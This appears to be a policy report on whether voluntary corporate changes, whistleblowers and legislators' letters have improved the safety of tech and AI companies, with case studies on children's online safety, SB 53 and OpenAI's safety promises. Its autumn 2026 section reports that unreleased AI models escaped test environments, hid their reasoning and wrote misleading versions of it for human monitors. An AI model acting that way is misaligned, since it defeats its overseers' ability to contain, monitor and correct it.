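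Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary changes influence the people who might otherwise demand a law. They ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants said how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary effort by companies and gave their opinion of the rule again.

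The voluntary efforts varied in depth and breadth. In the packaging example, companies promised containers with either 70 or 30 per cent recycled content, and either all companies or only half of them took part. Malhotra and his co-authors then used simulations to estimate how often supporters of the strict rule would prevail. Malhotra (2019) gives the main results:

| Voluntary effort by companies | How often supporters of the strict rule prevail |
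|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| All companies take part, with demanding standards | 4% |
| All companies take part, with weak standards | 16% |

A weak effort was almost as effective as a demanding one if every company joined. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental efforts, may work.

These percentages come from simulated contests over environmental rules, so they are not forecasts of what a legislature would do. Participants also learned exactly what the companies were doing, whereas legislators usually have to rely on the companies' own descriptions, which may make a weak effort look demanding.

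Pre-emption makes it harder to judge whether an inquiry succeeded. If a company improves a product after a hearing, legislators have changed its conduct but may have lost support for a law that would have required more. This could still be a good exchange if the law was unlikely to pass or badly designed.

### Social media after the hearings

Social media companies are more like AI developers than drug or cable companies are, and Congress has questioned them repeatedly. Mark Zuckerberg testified in April 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, and amid the criticism the company ran an advertising campaign promising to do more to protect its users. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told a Senate subcommittee about the company's internal research on Instagram and teenagers. In September 2025 campaigners were still urging Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety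 Act.

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024. Meta announced 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. The companies announced 42 of the changes in 2021, more than in any other year.

Wood, a former regulator, links that peak mainly to the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of standards for handling children's data that is backed by law and took full effect in September 2021. The code requires high-privacy settings by default unless a company can show a compelling reason for a different default. Of the 63 announcements that changed the defaults for children, 25 came in 2021, most of them in the summer or early autumn. Instagram began giving new users under 16 private accounts in July, before Haugen testified.

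The 2018 hearings did not produce a similar burst of new defaults. Between 2017 and 2020 the companies focused on tools that users had to switch on themselves, and they announced only 12 of the 63 default changes before 2021. But this is a weak test, because the 2018 hearings were not mainly about children.

Wood inferred these links from the timing of the changes and how closely they matched the legal requirements, without a comparison group. One of his smaller cases is more convincing because the company treated countries differently. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, showed the games website Poki evidence that it was not following the UK code. After eight months of discussions, Poki restricted its tracking of users and introduced high-privacy defaults, but only in the UK. If embarrassment had been the main reason, Poki would probably have made the changes elsewhere too.

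A separate review, *UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (2024), attributes 91 changes on six large platforms and products to the same code. The parent companies all belong to NetChoice, a trade group that has brought dozens of lawsuits against American states' privacy and safety laws for young people. The companies adapted to the UK law while their trade group fought comparable laws in the United States, which suggests that legal obligation influenced them more than persuasion did.

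The counts do not show that hearings alone changed the products. The hearings may still have made executives take the prospect of regulation more seriously, or helped build support for laws in other countries.

Wood also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed. He had no legal power to make them answer, and eight replied, with limited information. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the code, wrote to 55 companies about their compliance and went on to assess 44 and audit 11. Companies had more reason to cooperate with the office because it can fine them. In 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million for breaking data protection law, and TikTok appealed. A letter from an individual legislator attracts more publicity than one from a researcher but has no more legal force.

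### Announcing a change and making one that works

Wood counted announcements and did not test whether the changes worked. He called for further research on their benefits. An announced feature makes children safer only if the company builds it, it works as described, children use it, and it prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. Parental controls often fail the third condition because few parents use them.

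Meta introduced Teen Accounts, a package of automatic protections for teenagers on Instagram. In March 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta executive turned whistleblower, used test accounts to check whether the company's safety tools worked as described. According to Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that helped to publish the results, he worked over the summer with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group based at New York University and Northeastern University, to verify them.

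Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025) reports that Béjar and his colleagues judged 64 per cent of the safety tools they tested ineffective and found that 17 per cent worked as Meta had described. They tested 47 tools, according to *Instagram's Teen Accounts are Sugar Pills for Parents, not Safety for Kids*, so about 30 were ineffective and 8 worked as described. One tool was supposed to stop adults from messaging teenagers who did not follow them, but the testers found that adults could easily do so, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*.

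Meta rejected the report, saying it misrepresented how the tools work. The report's publishers were also campaigning for stricter laws, which gave them an interest in finding failures. The 64 per cent of tools classed as "ineffective" includes some that Meta had quietly discontinued as well as some that did not work, so it is not a failure rate for tools still in use. But a discontinued tool is a different kind of failure if Meta once offered it as evidence that the company was protecting children. On the day the report appeared, Meta announced that it was extending Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger.

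Other platforms had similar problems to Instagram. *Broken, Buried, or Missing* tested 86 advertised child safety features on four platforms, including Snapchat and TikTok, to see whether each worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. It found 51 of them broken, buried in the settings or missing, according to a Social Science Research Council website. On Snapchat, for example, adult accounts could find and message teenagers without restriction.

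Laws have not closed the gap between what companies announce and what results. A follow-up to Wood's research, the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), recorded 108 changes between 2024 and 2026 across 70 platforms, including some AI chatbots. It found that some major platforms had shifted from default protections towards tools that users must switch on, and it found significant evidence that risks to children persisted. Only five platforms answered requests for information, and several large ones said they lacked the resources to respond. Internet Policy Review's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* raises the possibility that platforms are learning to satisfy regulators while the underlying risks remain.

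Inspectors general check whether agencies have fixed a problem, and outside testers can partly do the same for companies. The Béjar report soon reached Congress, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) lists it among the documents for a hearing that December. But Béjar and his colleagues had no duty to repeat their tests the following year, and Meta had no duty to help them.

### When companies moved

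Companies made their clearest changes when they expected a binding rule, much as Feinstein's account of credible threats would predict for agencies. Ellison and Wolfram cite Stango's finding that larger credit card issuers were more likely to cut their interest rates after legislators threatened to cap them. A regulator's threat can work faster. In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and said it was considering measures that could force TikTok to suspend the service. TikTok then announced that it would do so voluntarily.

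Publicity can be enough when a company has little to lose by changing. In the same month, Snap switched off a feature that showed paying users how they ranked among a friend's contacts, after criticism that it made children anxious. Snap gave up very little, but checking users' ages properly would cost the platforms far more, because it could remove many of their younger users. Wood cites an estimate that six large platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to Americans under 18 in 2022. Only four of the 128 announcements he counted were about checking age.

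Companies also favoured measures that outsiders could see. The drug companies coordinated most closely on published list prices, and the cable companies appear to have adjusted their reported profits. During the oil price shocks of the late 1970s, large American producers tended to lower the price of home heating oil relative to the oil they sold to power companies when television news covered the subject heavily, according to research by Erfle and McMillan, summarised by Ellison and Wolfram. Householders notice their heating bills, but few know what power companies pay for fuel.

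Legislators can easily check a visible measure such as a default setting, because anyone can open an account and test it, but the company can also see where a small effort will look best. Publishing a safety report costs an AI company little, and outsiders can see that it has done so. Delaying a profitable model to fix the problems the report describes costs much more, and outsiders may never learn whether the company considered it. Legislators are therefore more likely to get the report than the delay, unless the company believes that a law or a regulator could force it to delay.

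## When do complaints and whistleblowers reveal the problems that matter?

Complaints are a good guide to problems when the people who see the problems can report them safely and have reason to report them accurately. At AI companies, these conditions hold more often for harm to users than for dangers inside the laboratory. A parent can complain about a chatbot that harmed a child, but an engineer who sees an unreleased model behave dangerously may have to give up money or a job to talk about it. Legislators who rely on such reports therefore have to decide how much to believe them, and how much reassurance to take when there are none.

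### When an alarm is believable

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, studied the question of belief with a game. An agency has proposed a new policy, and a legislator must either accept it or keep the existing one. The legislator doesn't know what the proposal would do, but an informant does. The game then has four steps:

1. The informant tells the legislator that the proposal is better or worse for her than the existing policy. This may be a lie.
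2. With probability v, a third party reveals the truth. An informant who lied then pays a penalty, t.
3. The legislator decides whether to pay for an investigation of her own.
4. She accepts or rejects the proposal.

An informant who lies loses t × v on average, so lying is worthwhile only if the informant would gain more than that.

Lupia and McCubbins found four conditions that help a legislator learn from an informant's message. If all four are missing, she learns nothing. The simplest is a shared interest, because an informant who wants the same outcome as the legislator has no reason to mislead her. A penalty for lying also helps, even if it is small and uncertain, such as a chance that others will expose the lie and damage the informant's reputation.

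The third condition is verification, which lets the legislator correct a lie before she acts on it. Informants who expect to be checked will also be more careful. A legislator can encourage verification by listening to rival informants, since each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

The last condition is a costly action. *Who Controls?*, a companion article by Lupia and McCubbins (1994), gives the example of an agency that must spend $100 to make a proposal. If the agency goes ahead, the change must be worth at least $100 to it. Similarly, someone who gives up a salary to raise an alarm probably believes the warning, but may still be wrong.

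A penalty for lying can make even a lie informative. In another example from the companion article, an adviser who lies must pay $10. The agency has proposed either X or Y, both of which would leave the legislator worse off. The adviser would gain $8 if she accepted X and $13 if she accepted Y. He would not pay $10 to gain $8, so if he recommends the proposal, she can infer that it is Y and reject it.

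The condition of shared interests is hard to meet in regulatory politics. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the groups who raise alarms about a regulator are usually those who gain or lose by its decisions, and that they tend to want more extreme outcomes than Congress does. Legislators generally know what an environmental group and a coal association each want from air quality rules, for example, and can discount their complaints accordingly. Such groups therefore need another source of credibility, such as evidence that outsiders can check. An alarm is also more credible when it goes against the interests of the person raising it, as when an employee who owns shares in a company warns the public about its products.

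### What an alarm and a silence are worth

The legislator in the model revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a probability after new evidence:

chance of a problem, given an alarm = (chance of a problem × chance of an alarm if there is one) ÷ overall chance of an alarm

Suppose that one company in ten has a serious safety problem, and that insiders raise alarms at 80 per cent of those companies and at 20 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 companies, insiders would raise 80 genuine alarms at the 100 with a serious problem and 180 false alarms at the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 alarms would be genuine, so a company where an insider raised an alarm would have about a 31 per cent chance of having a serious problem, compared with 10 per cent for companies overall.

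The table shows how the result changes if penalties for lying reduce false alarms, and if contracts then silence most of the staff who know about real problems.

| Real problems that insiders report | False alarms, as a share of companies without a problem | Chance of a problem after an alarm | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 80% | 2% | 82% | 2% |
| 10% | 2% | 36% | 9% |

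When a company's insiders can speak freely, a legislator who hears no complaints can lower their estimate of the chance of a problem from 10 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent. When contracts stop insiders from speaking, hearing no complaints lowers the estimate only to about 9 per cent, so the legislator learns almost nothing.

Silencing contracts can also make the remaining alarms less believable. In the last row, false alarms are as common as before but genuine ones have become rare, so an alarm raises the chance that there is a problem to only 36 per cent. This would not happen if the contracts discouraged false alarms just as strongly. The risks of speaking out improve the quality of alarms if they mainly deter people with weak evidence, but if they deter everyone, they mostly reduce the number of alarms.

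An alarm can be useful without proving that there is a problem. A 31 per cent chance of a serious problem could easily justify a letter or a private briefing, which require little effort from a committee, even if it would not justify taking a product off the market.

### Workers who do not complain

Studies of ordinary workplaces suggest that workers often stay silent even about violations they have suffered themselves. For *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed American workers in shops and food service. They asked about both violations and complaints, so they could count violations that no inspector had heard of. Of these workers, 38 per cent had experienced violations of labour standards, and 31 per cent had experienced serious ones involving the minimum wage, overtime or unpaid time.

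Of the workers who experienced violations, 26.5 per cent complained, mostly to management, and 1.4 per cent reported them to a state or federal agency. Among 1,000 workers like those studied, about 380 would have experienced a violation, about 100 would have complained to anyone, and about 5 would have told the government. Weil and colleagues attribute the gap to workers' fear of retaliation. Unionised workers complained to the government about eight times as often as other workers, which suggests that people speak more readily when an organisation can protect them, though unionised workplaces may also differ in other ways.

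Complaints are also a poor guide to where employers break the law. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compares complaints under the two main federal laws on wages and workplace safety with employers' actual compliance. Complaint rates varied widely between industries, but compliance explained only a small part of the variation. An agency that sends inspectors where complaints are most numerous will therefore miss some of the worst violators.

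Even when a complaint reaches the government, officials may not act on it. The federal wage office closed about 20 per cent of wage complaints in fiscal years 2014 to 2019 without taking action against the employer, according to *Fair Labor Standards Act*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The share varied considerably between district offices, so a worker's chance of getting a response depended partly on where they lived.

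Underpaid workers can check their own payslips, know roughly what the law requires, and may get money back if they complain. An AI engineer who worries about a model, by contrast, has no unpaid wages to recover and may not be sure that the company has broken any rule. The reporting rate of 1.4 per cent cannot be assumed to hold at AI laboratories, but it is a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

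### Who exposes corporate fraud

Fraud is a closer parallel to danger inside a laboratory, because companies hide it and outsiders may not know they are victims. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, drawn from lawsuits that shareholders brought between 1996 and 2004. It excludes cases that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, along with other doubtful ones. The companies rarely admitted wrongdoing when they settled, so some of the remaining cases may have been negligence or mistakes.

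Dyck and his co-authors then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings.

Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds. The media and regulators from outside the financial markets exposed 13 per cent each. Auditors, who check company accounts, exposed 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American financial markets, exposed 7 per cent. The true share for employees may be higher, because the researchers could not rule out that some had secretly tipped off journalists and others.

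Employees were much more likely to expose fraud when they could earn a reward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such cases are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries, and the difference remained after Dyck and colleagues accounted for other differences between industries. They found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

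This evidence is about detecting fraud. Executives may well commit less fraud if they expect their staff to report them, but a study of exposed cases can't measure this deterrent effect, because it has no data on frauds that never happened.

Without a reward, whistleblowing usually went badly for the employee. The whistleblower remained anonymous in 45 per cent of the cases that employees exposed. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the company allegedly dismissed the whistleblower, forced them to resign or significantly changed their duties. Many whistleblowers said they would not do it again.

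After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees who reported fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this affected how often they did so. The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 per cent after new standards made them more responsible for looking for fraud. The data end soon after these reforms, so the comparison covers only a short period, but it gives some reason to think that requiring people to look for problems achieves more than protecting those who happen to find them.

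These frauds may have been easier for outsiders to detect than a dangerous AI model would be. Access to inside information raised the chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger settlements. Journalists and analysts apparently thought the biggest frauds were worth investigating. They could start from published accounts and share prices, but there is no comparable public record for a model that a company has never released.

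### Dangers that only staff can see

Harm to users tends to lead to complaints, because users and their families know what a chatbot said, can often keep a copy, and can take it to a journalist, a lawyer or a state official. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at great risk (Fortune, 2026). Florida still has to prove the allegations, but it could learn about the product and its use without help from an OpenAI employee.

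If a model deceives its testers before release, there are no users to complain, and the danger may not have caused any losses yet. The company's own staff are then best placed to raise an alarm, but their pay often includes shares in the company. Because their financial interests are closer to the company's than to a legislator's, they are less likely to speak up, though their warnings are more believable.

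Some AI company employees have had to choose between money and the freedom to speak out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and a complaint about its contracts reached senators that summer. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

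Retaliation is also hard to establish from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part, and she denied the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a dismissal is a warning to everyone still at the company, because almost nobody can prove the real reason for it. Even if OpenAI's account is true, colleagues who don't know which side to believe may still decide that speaking up is dangerous.

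### Protection for AI whistleblowers

California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, removes part of the problem of legality by protecting some employees who report dangers even if the company has broken no other law. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter, or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them each month on the investigation.

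The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

SB 53's protections have some large gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may not be protected. They also don't cover disclosures to journalists. The law offers no reward like the one in the False Claims Act. It caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 15 to 30 per cent share would be $150,000 to $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million Kokotajlo had at stake.

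The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People who work with or for a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously, and the office can ask them further questions without learning who they are. EU-wide protection against retaliation for people who report breaches of the Act was due to begin in August 2026. Unlike a legislator, the AI Office can use formal powers over the company to follow up a report.

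Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect staff nationwide who report AI-related violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, health or national security. It would cover reports to members of Congress as well as to regulators, and companies could not use employment contracts to take these rights away. Federal protection was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to broaden it.

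If experience with corporate fraud is a guide, such a law might not lead many more staff to report problems. It is more likely to help those who have already decided to speak, by removing contracts as an obstacle.

### A complaint about a safety promise

The best-documented complaint under SB 53 came from an outside group, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic risks, to follow it, and not to make misleading statements about whether they are following it. Companies could once have abandoned such a plan without penalty, but SB 53 made it enforceable.

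Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's plan. At that level, the plan required special safeguards to stop a model from doing things like deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the plan's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only when a model could also operate independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and was relying on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

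The Midas Project wants stricter treatment of AI companies, so a legislator could reasonably discount its opinion of OpenAI. That matters less here because anyone can compare the plan with the safety report OpenAI published alongside the model. But published documents can settle only part of the dispute, because whether the model could operate independently for long periods depends on OpenAI's own tests and its experts' judgements.

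The complaint drew a public reply with some specific reasoning, though OpenAI had already given its interpretation of the plan in the safety report. It is harder to tell whether the complaint led to anything more. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. This is normal for a prosecutor, so the public may not learn for a long time whether a complaint has had any effect.

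### Warnings from insiders in autumn 2026

The year's most widely read warning about AI contained little new information. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). The announcement drew more than 115 million views within about a day.

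Coxon's warning had cost him his Anthropic equity. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he was criticising that company too. By Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning, this is good evidence that he meant what he said.

Coxon's resignation is much weaker evidence that Anthropic had done something wrong, because he did not say that it had. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners in future. Someone with that worry might resign from a careful company or a careless one, so his resignation does little to help a legislator tell which kind Anthropic is.

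Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had been making much the same point for some time. In February, Axios' *AI+* (2026) had reported warnings from experts at several AI companies, some of whom resigned in protest. A researcher still at Anthropic was arguably more specific than Coxon, saying the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

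The effect of Coxon's resignation on politicians is difficult to separate from that of other events. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's announcement, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI detailed questions as chair of a Senate subcommittee. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports the letter under a headline about the Anthropic warnings, but the letter concerned OpenAI's handling of a security breach in July, and Hawley said that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted it. A week after the resignation, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Coxon may have helped them by drawing public attention to the subject, but they already had a bill, and the summer's security incidents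 gave them a separate reason to push for it.

Coxon also cannot be credited with the companies' clearest safety measures at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic had already said in the summer that they were pausing some evaluations to add monitoring and safeguards, after their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems.

A larger group of insiders spoke to Axios in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies. These sources said that unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones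 at all. Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

The number of sources makes the report more believable, but by less than it might seem. With the figures in the first row of the table, a second independent alarm would raise the chance of a problem from 31 to 64 per cent, but colleagues who have seen the same test results or taken part in the same discussion are not independent, and two dozen of them could share one mistake. Unnamed sources also risk little by exaggerating. But a journalist who publishes false claims risks her reputation, and both companies had a chance to respond.

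In the statements Mills quotes, neither company denied that staff were worried. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. That delay is the most concrete fact in either reply, and a reporter obtained it without any legal power. But the statement, as Mills reports it, doesn't identify the model or the length of the delay, so outsiders can't check it. The article also didn't cause the delay if it had already happened when Axios asked.

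Four senators responded within a day. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reported that Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, while Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year, and Chris Van Hollen said that Congress had to act. These were public statements, not letters to the companies or summonses to a hearing. All four sat with the Democratic minority, so none chaired a committee that could have issued a subpoena.

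Legislators could still have written to the companies to ask which models had proved difficult to contain, in which tests, and who had decided to keep using them. The article's sources had described a general pattern without giving those details, perhaps because the details would have helped employers identify them. A legislator who wanted to act on the alarm would have had to get the details from the companies.

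## What did lawmakers' letters about AI safety promises obtain in 2024 and 2025?

Lawmakers who wrote to AI companies about safety promises in 2024 and 2025 usually got some kind of response and sometimes learned something new, but they rarely got the figures and dates that would have shown whether a company had kept its promise. The largest change in these cases came when OpenAI backed down over its staff contracts, about two months before senators wrote to the company.

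### Twelve questions for OpenAI

On 22 July 2024 Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent Sam Altman twelve questions about OpenAI's safety promises, treatment of staff and security. They were responding to alarms that others had raised. Their letter (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024) begins with a footnote to five news reports, one of which revealed that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week to meet a May launch date (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff*, 2024).

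The five senators, four Democrats and an independent, wrote as individuals, not for a committee, so they could not compel an answer. They asked for one by 13 August, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan quoted parts of Kwon's reply in a letter on 8 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). The table draws on their quotations and on press accounts, and gives seven of the twelve exchanges. The other five questions were about protecting models from theft, giving outside experts a role in testing and governance, monitoring models after release, publishing assessments of their effects, and documenting how OpenAI would meet its 2023 promises to the White House.

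| Senators' question | Kwon's answer | Specific, general or missing | New or already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honour its promise of 20% of computing power for safety research, and how? | Yes, and the promise always covered safety work across the company | General, with no figure for the power used | Promise public since 2023; this reading of it apparently new |
| 2. Will it refrain from enforcing permanent bans on criticising the company? | Yes, unless the ban binds both sides | Specific | Mostly public since May |
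| 3. Will it drop other terms that could punish critics, such as exclusion from share sales? | It has never cancelled anyone's vested shares and will not | Missing on share sales | Already public |
| 4. How can staff raise concerns, and have any done so about cybersecurity? | Through an anonymous "Integrity Line", introduced in March 2024 | Specific on the hotline, missing on past concerns | Launch date apparently new |
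| 6. Does it forbid retaliation, as it requires its suppliers to do? | Yes, in its employee handbook, which also allows reports to government agencies | Specific | Apparently new |
| 7. Can independent experts test its systems before release? | It consulted more than 100 outside experts on GPT-4o's risks | Specific | Unclear |
| 9. Will it commit to giving US agencies its next major model to test before release? | It is "moving towards an agreement" with the US AI Safety Institute | General, with no firm commitment | New |

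Kwon gave the most detail about arrangements he could describe without revealing how well they worked. A legislator can't tell whether staff trust a hotline from its launch date without also knowing how many have used it and what happened to them.

Kwon's answer on share sales is the least satisfactory of the seven. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so employees generally need the company to organise a sale before they can cash them in. An employee excluded from those sales would still own the shares but might be unable to sell them. The senators asked specifically about this tactic, but Kwon ruled out a different one. The omission may have been careless rather than calculated, because OpenAI had little to gain from excluding former staff and would have looked better if it had promised not to. It still left former employees with a reason to hesitate before speaking to a journalist.

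Warren and Trahan made good use of the information Kwon did provide. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised any of the employees involved. Kwon had mentioned a "Deployment Safety Board" that would approve the release of models above a certain capability level, so they asked what that level was. They also requested a list of every time a product had bypassed the company's safety procedures. A general assurance would not answer any of these questions, and several depended on details in Kwon's reply.

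The table may slightly understate what the senators obtained. In the days after their letter, OpenAI posted several statements on X about its safety committee, its plan for dangerous capabilities and its revision of staff contracts. The Decoder's *U.S. senators demand details on OpenAI’s safety practices and working conditions* describes these posts as "possibly in response" to the letter. Facts that a company publishes a week before it replies to an inquiry will not look new in the reply, even if the inquiry prompted the company to publish them.

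### What the 20 per cent promise meant

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Compute is the computing power AI researchers need for their experiments, and it is usually scarce.

The senators described this as a promise of 20 per cent of OpenAI's "computing resources", which is a much larger commitment. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and 1,000 by July 2027. The original promise would amount to 20 units, or 2 per cent of the later total, while the senators' version would amount to 200. The original promise also had no schedule, so OpenAI could delay most of the allocation until 2027 without breaking it.

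Kwon's wording was compatible with the 2023 announcement. He wrote of the resources OpenAI "had secured" and of "a multi-year period", but he did not point out that the senators had asked about a bigger commitment. A reader who didn't know the announcement could easily have thought he was confirming the senators' version.

Kwon also wrote that the promise had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces a 1 August post on X in which Altman wrote much the same. The 2023 announcement partly supports them, since OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI dedicated the compute to one problem, the alignment of superintelligence. "Safety efforts" is much broader and could include filters that stop today's chatbots from giving dangerous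 advice. The promise will be far easier to keep if OpenAI may count all such work.

The senators cited in a footnote a Fortune report from two months earlier, in which half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work said the team never received the promised compute. An 18-month *New Yorker* investigation later found that the team had received only 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute before the company dissolved the team in May 2024, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*.

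That figure is second-hand, and it doesn't refute Kwon, because the team could have received 1 or 2 per cent while other safety researchers used much more. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the total, so outsiders can't tell whether they did. The four years end in July 2027. Until then, a complete set of accounts would show whether OpenAI was on course to keep its promise, but might not show that it had literally broken it.

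Journalists therefore learned more about this promise from unnamed insiders than five senators learned by asking the company. The senators might have learned more by asking narrower questions, such as how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much of the promised fifth it had used since, and which teams had used it. OpenAI might have refused to disclose commercially sensitive totals, but it could still have given the fraction used, and a refusal would have been easier to recognise than Kwon's answer.

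### The contracts

In mid-May 2024 the news site Vox exposed contracts that banned departing OpenAI employees from ever criticising the company, on pain of losing their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign them. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the ban applied even to criticism based on public facts. OpenAI quickly apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. The order of later events limits how much credit legislators can take.

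| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Vox reports on the contracts |
| 23 May | The press reports an OpenAI memo releasing former employees from the ban |
| 1 July | Whistleblowers write to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a complaint they have filed |
| 13 July | The *Washington Post* reports the complaint |
| 19 July | Senator Chuck Grassley's staff ask OpenAI for records, and ask again on 29 July |
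| 22 July | Schatz and four colleagues write to OpenAI |
| July, exact date unclear | OpenAI sends staff a second notice and updates its documents |
| 31 July | Kwon replies to Schatz and his colleagues |
| 1 August | Grassley writes to OpenAI |
| 8 August | Warren and Trahan write to OpenAI |

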